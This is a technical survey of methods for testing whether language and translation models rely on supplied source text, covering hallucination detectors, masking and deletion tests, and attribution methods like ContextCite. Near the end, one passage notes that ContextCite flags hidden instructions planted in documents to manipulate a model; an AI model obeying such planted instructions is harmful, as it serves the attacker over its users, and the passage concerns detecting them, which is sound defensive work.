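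ALTI+, the method of *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimates contributions from the vectors inside the network. It writes the output y of an attention layer as a sum of vectors T_j, one for each input token, and gives more credit to tokens whose vectors are close to the sum:

contribution of token j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T_j‖) / (the same quantity summed over all tokens)

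The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose y = (2, 1) is the sum of (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The size of y is 3, and the two vectors are at distances of 1 and 2 from it. Subtracting these distances from 3 gives 2 and 1, so the contributions are 2/3 and 1/3. ALTI+ multiplies the contributions along each path through the layers, then adds the products for all paths that lead back to a source token.

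The researchers then inserted a placeholder for an unknown word into the target prefix. They counted the new translation as a hallucination when its BLEU score was at most 3 and the original translation's was at least 20. In these cases, the model made little use of the source. The disturbance was in the prefix, as in the experiment of Voita and colleagues, so a shift in credit away from the source isn't surprising.

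The source's contribution also varies between languages. In a multilingual model, it was much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. The researchers suspect that the model behaves much as it does when it hallucinates when translating into Zulu or Xhosa, but they call for further research. A detector with a threshold chosen for one language pair could therefore raise far too many or too few alarms for another.

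### Comparison with a model that has no source

Removing the source gives a trained model an unfamiliar input. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) avoided this by training a second model of the same design that never receives a source. The task was to write the first sentence of a biography from a table of facts. The training data were noisy, since about 62% of the human-written sentences contained information that was not in the table.

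Suppose that a table gives a person's profession as "writer" but no nationality, and the human sentence calls the person "a french writer". After "is a", the model with the table puts most of its probability on the profession. The model without the table spreads its probability over everything that could follow, including nationalities, so it may well give "french" the higher probability. Filippova took this as a sign that "french" was unsupported. The noise score of a sentence is the share of its words that meet two conditions:

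- the model with the source predicts a different word;
- the model without the source gives the actual word a higher probability.

Filippova sorted the training examples into five bands by this score and added a tag for the band to each input. To generate new sentences, she gave the trained model the tag for the cleanest band. Human raters judged 66% of its sentences faithful to the table, against 51% for the same model without tags. The sentences conveyed as many facts from the table as those written without tags, 4.5 on average. The scores must therefore have contained useful information about noise, though the experiment didn't check them against labels for individual words.

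The score can't be used unchanged to find hallucinations in a model's own output. If the model always writes its most probable word, no word can meet the first condition, so every sentence scores 0. An experimenter could drop that condition and compare only the two probabilities. But even if a model without the source can predict a word, the main model may still have used the source to predict it, an objection Voita and colleagues raise against a similar method that uses an auxiliary decoder.

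### Hallucinations caused by the source

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, provoked hallucinations with small changes to the source. They took 50,000 English sentences from the training data of an English-Chinese Transformer and changed them in three ways:

- deleting each character with a probability of 10%;
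- capitalising the first letter of each word with a probability of 10%;
- inserting a random token at the beginning.

The researchers counted the translation of an altered sentence as hallucinated if it had almost no overlap with the translation of the original sentence and was not a copy of the source. The original translation also had to be reasonably good. This gave 623 pairs of normal and hallucinated translations from misspelling, 270 from capitalisation and 1,307 from insertion. One sentence was about Republicans abroad not holding an election of their own. After a few misspellings such as "Repulicans" and "runing", the model wrote in Chinese that administrators have the right to keep or delete comments.

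Using relevance propagation, Xu and colleagues found that the source's total contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinated translations, by about 0.1. They attribute the disagreement with Voita and colleagues to the artificial prefixes in the earlier experiment. The result makes sense for hallucinations of this kind, because a change in the source triggered them.

They also tested whether a hallucinating model relies on the source's end token, which often receives much of the attention in Transformers. The end token accounted for 11.2% of the source's contribution in normal translations and 10.8% in hallucinated ones, so its share was not a useful sign of hallucination.

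Two other patterns did distinguish hallucinated translations from normal ones. In hallucinated translations, fewer source tokens made a large contribution, and tokens near the beginning of the sentence contributed disproportionately. The contributions also stayed nearly the same from one output step to the next, whereas in normal translation the model moves through the source, so different words contribute at different steps.

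To measure this, Xu and colleagues used the cosine similarity between the lists of source contributions at successive steps:

cos(R_t, R_{t+1}) = (R_t · R_{t+1}) / (‖R_t‖ ‖R_{t+1}‖)

If three source words contribute 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 at one step and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 at the next, the similarity is 0.5. If the contributions don't change, it is 1. The researchers also averaged contributions over windows of two or three steps before comparing them.

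The next table gives the average difference between hallucinated and normal translations, in standard deviations. "Repetitive" hallucinations contain many more repeated phrases than the source.

| Measure | Repetitive | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens with a large contribution, from relevance propagation | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| The same, from attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Similarity between steps, from relevance propagation | +3.16 | +2.16 |
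| The same, from attention weights | +1.92 | −1.10 |

For fluent hallucinations, which are the most likely to mislead a reader, the attention weights gave the opposite result on both measures. Attention moved around the source more than usual, while the measured contributions hardly changed. An attention heatmap for a fluent hallucination can therefore look like one for a normal translation.

### A detector built from these patterns

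Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on about 1,000 examples made by perturbing the source. Its inputs were the similarity between steps and the contributions of a few tokens at each end of the source. They tested it on hallucinations that had arisen without perturbation. Three bilingual annotators labelled 423 German-English translations of European Union legislation and 408 English-Chinese translations of TED talks, counting a translation as a hallucination if large parts of it were unrelated to the source. They found 189 hallucinations among the German-English translations and 111 among the English-Chinese ones.

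The table gives the F1 score and the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen translation without one, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Detector | German-English F1 | German-English AUC | English-Chinese F1 | English-Chinese AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 81.2 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 96.5 |
| Relevance propagation without similarity between steps | 50.7 | 76.6 | 58.3 | 80.0 |
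| The full set of features, from attention weights | 67.4 | 70.1 | 47.7 | 68.6 |
| LASER, an external measure of sentence similarity | 65.0 | 89.5 | 58.9 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R, a language model trained on artificial hallucinations | 33.8 | 45.6 | 88.6 | 93.3 |

Most of the classifier's success came from the similarity between steps, and removing the contributions of individual source tokens hardly changed its AUC. Its performance also dropped less than that of the large external models when the type of text changed. XLM-R did well on TED talks but was no better than guessing on legislation.

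Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary use than in these test sets. Among 10,000 news sentences, only 45% of the classifier's 20 most suspicious cases were hallucinations. Keeping only the sentences flagged by both the classifier and LASER, each set to flag 1% of the sentences, left nine cases with a precision of 89%, presumably eight hallucinations. But the combination misses many hallucinations, and it caught only 46% of those in the labelled German-English translations.

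The classifier also missed a hallucination in which the model mistranslated a long stretch of rare or unknown words. The researchers attribute such errors to the unfamiliar words rather than to abnormal model behaviour during generation.

Because similarity between steps matters, another perturbation test could give each output step the context vector from an earlier step while keeping the current decoder state. In a normal translation, this should change many content words, because the current step depends on a different part of the source. If the contributions are static across steps, it should change fewer. Xu and colleagues measured contributions but didn't try this intervention.

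### Source contribution on human-labelled translations

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) provides a larger set of labelled translations. It used ten detection methods to pick suspicious cases from 1.8 million German-English translations, and people annotated 3,415 of them. In one example, the German describes going up to a hotel room, opening the windows and marvelling at the view, but the translation is "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

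In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used ALTI+ to calculate the source's average contribution to the words of each translation, and treated a low average as a sign of hallucination. For hallucinations fully detached from the source, the AUC was 98.7. With the threshold set to catch 90% of these, 67% of the flagged translations were fully detached, compared with 31% for the best earlier method, which used the model's own average log-probability.

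Source contribution worked much less well when Dale and colleagues counted all 323 hallucinations, including repetitive and partly detached ones, and its AUC fell to 84.9. At the threshold that caught 90% of the hallucinations, only 12.5% of the flagged translations were hallucinations, barely more than the 9.5% that flagging every translation would give.

Averaging the source's contribution over all the words is a poor way to find a few unsupported ones. If the source contributes 60% to each normal word and 20% to each hallucinated one, a 20-word translation with four hallucinated words would still average 52%. A normal translation with many predictable function words could easily score as low. Dale and colleagues give a similar explanation.

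They also generated several alternatives for each suspicious translation and used source contribution to choose among them. This worked about as well as choosing with COMET-QE, an external model for judging translation quality.

Dale and colleagues' success in detecting fully detached hallucinations by their low source contribution seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found slightly higher source contributions in hallucinated output. The two groups used different measures and language pairs, and Xu and colleagues examined total source contribution only for hallucinations they had provoked by changing the source. A misspelled word can trigger an unrelated sentence that the model memorised in training, in which case the source does contribute to the output. Natural hallucinations may more often begin when the model stops relying on the source. Nobody has compared the two measures on the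 same translations, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters. In the model that Dale and colleagues studied, a low source contribution is good evidence of a fully detached hallucination, but a translation with a normal source contribution may still be hallucinated.

### Unusual attention

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same translations to test whether hallucinations have unusual attention. For each translation, they averaged the last layer's cross-attention weights over all heads and output steps. This gives one number π_i for each of the n source positions. They then measured how far these numbers are from equal:

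distance from uniform = ½ Σ_i |π_i − 1/n|

With four source positions and averages of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.45. With averages of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.1. A large distance means that attention stayed on a few positions throughout the sentence.

This resembles the Uniform test, but Guerreiro and colleagues never gave the model equal attention weights or checked whether its output changed. Their score only measures how much the Uniform test would change the average attention.

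They also measured the distance between each translation's attention and that of good translations of similar length, and averaged the four smallest distances. Their combined detector used this second distance unless the first was already extreme. The table below gives AUC values from their experiments. LaBSE, like LASER, is an external model that measures how similar the source and the translation are in meaning.

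| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Repetitive | Partly detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform | 80.4 | 96.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| Distance from good translations | 84.2 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 77.6 |
| Both distances combined | 87.2 | 96.6 | 85.7 | 78.9 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.3 | 98.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| Average log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 71.1 | 80.2 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.9 | 84.6 | 89.7 |

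Comparison with good translations was especially helpful for detecting repetitive hallucinations. Simple log-probability was the best internal method for detecting partly detached hallucinations, but it did not come close to LaBSE. Even the combined detector wrongly flagged 48% of the other translations when it caught 90% of all hallucinations.

The combined detector missed some cases in which the model had copied the German sentence instead of translating it. The attention moved through the source word by word, as in a good translation. The annotators counted these copies as fully detached hallucinations, though every word comes from the source. Copying is an extreme case of output that depends on its source but is useless as a translation.

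### Masking the document behind a summary

The detectors for translation estimate dependence without changing the source. CoCo, a method for summaries, is closer to a perturbation test. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, hid parts of a document and measured how much less probable a summary became:

CoCo = average over key words of [p(y_t | X, y_<t) − p(y_t | X′, y_<t)]

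Here X is the document, X′ is the document with parts masked, and y_<t is the summary before word t. The score includes only key words, such as nouns and verbs. Xie and colleagues left out words such as conjunctions because these often have high probabilities and could dominate the score.

In one example, an article reports that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta on Monday. The summary calls him "the American", which is true but isn't in the article. "American" scored 0.03, "Augusta" 0.41 and "Monday" 0.63.

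Xie and colleagues computed these probabilities with a separate model from the one that wrote the summary, to avoid the summarizing model's biases. CoCo therefore tests whether the article makes the word easier for another model to predict, rather than whether the summarizing model depended on the article. The former is arguably closer to what a reader wants to know.

They compared four ways of masking by measuring how well the scores from each correlated with human ratings of factual consistency. The ratings covered 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 239 from the XSum dataset, and 1,200 from SummEval, which also uses CNN and Daily Mail articles. A correlation of 100 would mean perfect agreement.

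| What the mask hides | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key words only | 55.8 | 19.0 | 42.7 |
| Five words centred on each key word | 57.3 | 18.7 | 43.6 |
| Whole sentences containing key words | 58.8 | 24.1 | 42.0 |
| The entire document | 55.3 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| Best other method | 49.2 | 20.0 | 38.0 |

Masking whole sentences worked best on the first two datasets, and masking five words worked best on the third. Masking too little lets the model infer the missing word from its surroundings, just as a translation model can recover a word from neighbouring source states. Masking everything makes the input so unfamiliar that the model may give almost every word a probability near zero.

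Masking the entire document makes CoCo little more than the word's ordinary probability given the full document, yet this version still reached a correlation of 55.3 on CNN/Daily Mail, only 3.5 points below the best result. Much of CoCo's success may therefore come from the ordinary probability rather than from the comparison with a masked document. Xie and colleagues don't report the correlation for that probability alone, the obvious control.

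CoCo also favours copying. *The Exploration of Knowledge-Preserving Prompts for Document Summarisation* (2023) found that CoCo gave higher scores to summaries with exact words from the article than to summaries closer to the human-written reference, although the latter were often more consistent with the facts. This is partly to be expected, since three of the four masks depend on finding the summary's key words in the document. If a summary says "physician" where the article says "doctor", the mask may leave "doctor" visible, and the probability of "physician" hardly falls.

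### The attention tests as detectors

No published study appears to have checked ZeroOutMax, Uniform or RandomPermute against human labels for hallucinations. The ALTI+ results for source contribution make it plausible that these tests could detect fully detached translations, but don't establish it, because ALTI+ doesn't measure the effect of an intervention.

We might also expect the opposite result, because the model tends to be less confident when it hallucinates, which is why log-probability works fairly well as a detector on the 3,415 translations. If hallucinated words are only slightly more probable than the next most likely words, they could change more often than correct ones when the source is perturbed. The faithfulness score would then make a hallucinated translation look especially dependent on its source.

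This can be tested on the labelled translations, because the researchers also released the model that produced them. An experimenter could apply the tests to the model's cross-attention, with the precautions that Transformers need, and calculate what share of each translation's content words is preserved. The experimenter should compare words with a similar original lead, or the result might only reflect the model's confidence. The tests would be worth using if they improved on log-probability and source contribution, which are already available without perturbation.

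A good result would still apply only to a small translation model. The model that produced the labelled translations has about 77 million parameters, and Guerreiro and colleagues leave larger models built on pretrained language models to future research. The labels describe this model's errors, so they can't just be reused for a newer one. Someone who wants to use these detectors on a current language model has to collect that model's output and have people label it.

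## Testing whether a model uses a whole supplied document

Companies usually provide their most capable language models through an interface that accepts and returns text, so outside experimenters can't change the attention weights. They can still change the document that accompanies a question and see whether the answer changes. There are four common ways to do this, and each roughly corresponds to one of the internal tests.

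| Change to the text | Closest internal test | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the document | ZeroOut, which empties the context vector | ZeroOut leaves source information in the decoder state, whereas removing the text leaves none anywhere |
| Replace it with an irrelevant document | A context vector borrowed from an unrelated sentence | The model can recognise that the document is off topic and decline to answer |
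| Alter the decisive fact | RandomPermute, which points the model to the wrong evidence | A shuffle only rearranges what the source contains, whereas an alteration adds a new fact and so predicts a particular new answer |
| Delete one passage at a time | ZeroOutMax | The experimenter has no attention weights to show which passage to delete, and the model processes the remaining text afresh |

All four changes alter the input before the model processes it, so they test whether the answer depends on the document by any route. Blocking attention inside the model instead tests particular routes. But changing the input also gives the model a different text to interpret, and its response to that text can be misleading.

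### Correct and random context in translation

Some translation models receive the preceding sentences along with the one being translated. These sentences can matter when translating a passage like "One of the Chinese worked in an amusement park. It was closed for the season." into German. German has three words for "it", and the right one here is "er", because the German word for "amusement park" is masculine. The second sentence alone doesn't show what "it" refers to.

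In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) tested whether translation models use the context they are given. They trained small Transformers to translate TED talks from English into German and French. At test time, they supplied either the five preceding sentences and the model's own translations of them, or a similar number of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

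One model processed the preceding sentences and the current one as a single text, and its BLEU scores fell when random tokens replaced the preceding sentences. Another model, which had separate encoders for the preceding sentences, had the best BLEU scores for both languages. It scored about the same with random tokens, so its good translations evidently didn't depend on the content of those sentences.

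Mohammed and Niculae also measured how much the context C raised the probability of a translation y of the sentence x:

CXMI = average of [log p(y | x, C) − log p(y | x)]

A positive value means that the context helped. For the single-text model, random tokens made the value negative.

BLEU covers all the words in a translation, and few of them depend on the preceding sentences, so the score could stay the same even if the model made some use of context. The researchers therefore examined pronouns separately, using ALTI+ to estimate how much the word that "it" refers to contributed to the model's prediction of the German pronoun, and how much the preceding sentences contributed as a whole.

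| Model | Word that "it" refers to | All preceding sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Single text | 2.86% | 78.09% |
| Separate encoders | 0.07% | 2.36% |
| Trained only on single sentences | 1.69% | 89.71% |

The pronoun results confirm that the model with separate encoders hardly used the context. The last model had never received preceding sentences in training, and its translations became much worse when it was given them. Yet the context's share of the measured contribution was larger in this model than in either of the others. A large total contribution from a document therefore does not show that the model uses it well.

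Random tokens don't form sentences, so they could harm the single-text model's translations simply by being unlike its training data. *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (2023) describes a milder test that replaced the preceding sentences with random ones. Models with separate encoders again had similar scores with real or random context, so this finding doesn't depend on using random tokens.

### Removing and replacing retrieved passages

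In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested such a system, built on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The system supplied three passages per question. The prompt included an instruction to answer only from these passages, or to reply "Not enough information" if they weren't sufficient. Fasolino used 37 different questions, repeating some, for a total of 147 runs per condition.

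| Passages supplied | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| None | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

Removing the passages and replacing them with irrelevant ones seem to give opposite results. Accuracy was about six points higher without any passages, as if the model didn't need them, but it fell to zero with irrelevant passages, as if every correct answer depended on the original ones.

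The main reason is probably the instruction. "Answer only from the context" makes no sense without a context, so when Fasolino supplied no passages, he told the model to use its own knowledge. He acknowledges that the conditions are therefore not strictly matched. The model could answer most of the questions from its own knowledge, but with irrelevant passages the prompt told it not to. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with the retrieved ones, which evidently didn't contain the answer.

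The six-point difference is nine runs out of 147. The questions were also about well-known people and places, so the result can't be used as a general estimate of how much retrieval helps. It does show that a poor search combined with a strict instruction can make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

The zero shows that the model checked whether the passages covered the question, but not that its correct answers in the first condition came from the passages. A model could detect that a passage covers the topic and then answer from memory.

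To separate the effect of the document from that of the instruction, an experimenter can give the model the retrieved passages, the irrelevant ones and an empty document, each with the same strict instruction to use only the supplied text. The experimenter can then repeat all three tests while allowing the model to use other knowledge.

### Altering the decisive fact

Suppose an experimenter takes a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and changes "Paris" to "Madrid". If the model then answers "Madrid", it almost certainly took the answer from the passage, because it is unlikely to have learned that answer in training. This result is more informative than just any change in the output, which could have many causes.

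Fasolino altered passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. The next table groups the runs by the number of passages that his software actually changed. "Correct answers lost" is the share of originally correct answers that became incorrect, counting abstentions as incorrect.

| Passages changed | Runs | Correct answers lost | Altered content in the answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
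| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

In the first row, the software had tried to alter at least one passage but found nothing to change, which happened often. When Fasolino requested new numbers in all three passages, the software changed all three in only 6% of runs, because most passages contained no suitable number. If he had not logged the edits, the failed edits would have looked like evidence that the model resisted false information. Shuffling the source states and letting the model recompute its attention is an equivalent mistake. An earlier version of the study had the opposite fault, because its supposedly clean baseline contained one altered passage.

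After the edit, the model stopped answering correctly far more often than it repeated the altered content. Many of the lost answers were probably abstentions, which show that the edit had an effect but not where the model would have found its answer. The categories also overlap. In 57.6% of the answers that contained altered content, the model declined to commit to it, for example by quoting the false value and then calling the context insufficient. It is best to record correctness, altered content and abstention separately.

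Altered names and numbers each appeared in 15.2% of answers, but inserted negations appeared in only 1.1%. The 1.1% is a lower bound because the scoring counted only explicit negative wording. A new name or number still makes a better test because it is easy to recognise in the answer.

With all three passages altered, 28% of the originally correct answers remained correct. The model may have answered these from memory despite the instruction, or the automatic edits may have changed a name or number that the question didn't ask about. An experimenter should therefore check by hand that the fact needed to answer the question has changed.

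### Deleting one example from a puzzle

Deleting part of a document is most informative when the experimenter knows in advance which questions need that part. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives example phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, followed by new phrases to translate. The examples contain all the information a solver needs.

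Their *Question Damage Score* estimates how many questions become unanswerable when one example disappears. They first split all the examples into words at the spaces and find the words that occur in only one example. A question needs a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. The score of example j is then

D_Q(j) = number of questions that need at least one word found only in example j

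In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, "hoti" ("is") occurs only in the third example. Two questions need this word, so deleting that example should make both unanswerable. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example whose deletion removed a word that a question needed.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026. They told the models to use only the puzzle and to write "N/A" if they couldn't solve a question. For each puzzle, they deleted either a random example or the one with the highest score. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers, with abstentions counted as wrong.

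| Model | All examples | Random example deleted | Highest-scoring example deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 |

A large fall was unlikely, because deleting one example damages only some of a puzzle's questions. It is more striking that the models rarely abstained. Excluding puzzles on which a model had abstained even with all the examples, GPT-5.4 abstained on none of the 106 shortened puzzles, Gemini on two and Claude on 21. Ten of Claude's 21 had lost a random example and 11 the highest-scoring one, so its caution hardly depended on which example was deleted. Fasolino's model, by contrast, abstained every time it received irrelevant passages. A missing example is much harder to notice than irrelevant passages, because the puzzle still looks complete.

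Majmudar and Filatova then gave Gemini the answer key to the original puzzle and asked whether each shortened version was still solvable. In 21 puzzles, Gemini called a version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original. In seven of these it scored higher, including a Cherokee puzzle where its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. The researchers argue that reasoning from the remaining examples can't easily explain these scores, and suggest that the published puzzles may have been in the model's training data.

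The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The scores are for whole puzzles, so a rise may come entirely from undamaged questions. A model can also get the same score with different answers, and one of the 21 is a puzzle on which Gemini scored zero each time. Each model attempted each version only once. Deletions that Gemini classified as harmless lowered its score by as much as 0.40, which suggests that scores vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to missing information.

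The Pali puzzle is a clearer case. Gemini scored 0.88, or seven of the eight questions, both before and after the deletion, so it must have correctly answered at least one of the two questions that need "hoti". But a careful solver could do this without remembering anything. One question is to translate "rājo gāmassa devo hoti", and the puzzle supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god". "Is" is an obvious guess for the remaining word, and the solver can then use "hoti" in the other question.

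A correct answer after removal can mean that the model remembered the puzzle, knew something of the language, inferred the missing piece from what remained, or guessed. With no examples, the three models still averaged between 0.15 and 0.27, so knowledge and guesswork together account for some correct answers. Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to separate these explanations. Their score also doesn't always reflect what is missing, because a word that occurs only once may share its stem or ending with others.

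### Documents the model already knows

If a model was trained on a document, its answer may stay the same when the document is removed from the prompt. This doesn't prove that the model didn't use the document when it was there. The original answer could have come from either the prompt or training, and the output doesn't show which.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a sign of this inside the model. They ran nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with and without a Wikipedia passage and compared the internal vectors at the last token. For each selected layer ℓ, they calculated

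shift_ℓ = (h_ℓ^with − h_ℓ^without) · v_ℓ

The two h's are the vectors with and without the passage, and v_ℓ is the direction along which such differences vary most. A simple classifier used mainly these shifts to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods based on the probability the model assigned to the passage's text.

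Yu and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show which source any single answer used. A model can still take an answer from a supplied document that it saw in training. Their classifier detects an average difference between two groups of passages, and the labels for those groups are uncertain. They treated passages from before March 2017 as seen and passages from after February 2018 as unseen, but the models came out in 2024 and may have been trained on both. The classifier could partly be distinguishing older articles from newer ones. On another dataset, MIMIR, it did no better than chance.

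An experimenter with only text access can better address the problem by altering the fact, since the model can't have memorised a newly invented value. They can also write a document about invented people and events, which makes removal informative again.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the document. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined wrong answers to questions that were supplied with text containing the right answer. In 66% of cases, the first token of the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens. They conclude that the model had recognised the relevant context but given it too little priority. Confirming that the document caused the token's high rank would require comparing its rank with and without the document.

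### Facts that appear twice

Deleting one passage at a time can fail completely when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose that passages A and B both say that a meeting is on Tuesday, and that the model gives "Tuesday" these probabilities:

| Passages left in the document | Probability of "Tuesday" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 |
| A only | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.15 |

Deleting either passage alone lowers the probability by 0.01, but deleting both lowers it by 0.81. An experimenter who tried only single deletions would therefore conclude that neither passage matters. If the experimenter can see only the text of the answer, the single deletions produce no visible change.

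Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE for contexts with repeated information. It starts from the conditional mutual information

I(C_i; T | all other passages)

This is the information about T, the model's next-token prediction, that passage C_i adds to that in the other passages. RISE divides each passage's value by the sum of all passages' values. The aim is to stop a fact from seeming more important merely because the prompt repeats it.

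Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the aim of RISE with a visitor who asks three people the way to a café. The first two say left, the third says right, and the visitor turns left. They want the explanation to credit the first person and give the second almost nothing. But under their mathematics, both copies of an exact duplicate score zero, because each adds nothing once the other is known. RISE therefore misses duplicated passages, just as deleting one passage at a time does. In their test with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the two methods also had identical average results on both measures.

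A result of zero correctly indicates that the model doesn't need this particular copy, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't depend on the fact. To credit the first copy, a method has to consider the passages in some order. In the example, adding A to an empty document raises the probability by 0.80, and adding B afterwards raises it by 0.01. If B comes first, the credits are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each passage 0.405, which adds up to the full 0.81.

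The simplest remedy is to find every passage that states or implies the fact and delete them together. Deleting each pair of passages in turn is possible for short documents, since ten passages have only 45 pairs, but it would still miss a fact that appears in three passages.

### Many random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at once instead. Their method makes a number of shortened documents, each keeping every sentence with a probability of one half. For each version, it calculates the probability p that the model would give its original answer. It then fits a linear model:

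log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

Here v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, and w_i is the sentence's estimated influence. The left-hand side converts a probability between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, which suits a linear model better. The fitting procedure also sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. In one example, the method required 32 shortened versions of a 98-sentence document, while deleting each sentence in turn would have required 98.

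Two copies of a fact are both missing in about a quarter of the shortened documents, so the method can detect redundant sentences. With five copies, all of them would be missing in only one shortened document in 32. In the Tuesday example, fitting the formula to the four combinations without any penalty on the weights gives A and B a weight of about 2.5 each. The fit is poor, predicting a probability of 0.35 with neither passage, 0.86 with one and 0.99 with both, instead of 0.15, 0.95 and 0.96. This is because a linear model assumes that each sentence has the same effect whatever else is present, which is not true of redundant sentences.

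Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on summaries and answers by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the sentences with the highest weights and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. With just 32 shortened documents, their method matched or beat the alternatives, including deleting one sentence at a time. Ranking sentences by average attention worked almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. This is further evidence that the usefulness of attention weights as a guide can depend on the model.

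The method finds the sentences that led a model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. This helps when the model misreads its source, because the misread sentence should receive a high weight. It also helps when someone has hidden an instruction in a document to manipulate the model. In experiments with such attacks, the hidden instruction was the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

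ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide. An experimenter could instead record whether the answer stays the same for each shortened document and fit ContextCite's model to those results. That loses a lot of information, so it would take many more shortened documents.

### Choosing tests with text access only

The first step is to run the unchanged prompt several times. When Fasolino gave his model the same prompt twice, the answers were word-for-word identical in only 88.4% of runs, but the number of correct answers differed by one. It therefore makes sense to compare the facts in the answers rather than the wording, and to count a change only if it happens more often than it does when the prompt is unchanged.

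If there is time for only one test, altering the decisive fact is usually the best choice. The new value should be plausible but hard to guess, and the experimenter should change it everywhere it appears in the document. Removing the document makes a good second test, with an instruction that allows the model to use its own knowledge both times. Together they distinguish cases that neither can distinguish alone:

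| | The answer follows the altered fact | The answer keeps the original fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct without the document** | The model knew the answer but used the document | The model probably answered from memory |
| **Wrong without the document** | The model depended on the document | The edit probably missed a copy or a clue elsewhere in the text |

Replacing the document with an irrelevant one instead tests whether the model's output acknowledges that it lacks support. The prompt should include an instruction to answer only from the document. Removing just the decisive passage from the original document makes the test harder and closer to what happens when a search returns almost the right material.

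Once the answer has changed to match an altered fact, it is worth deleting passages one at a time to find which one the answer came from. If no single deletion changes the answer, the next step is to delete every passage that contains the fact, then restore them one at a time.
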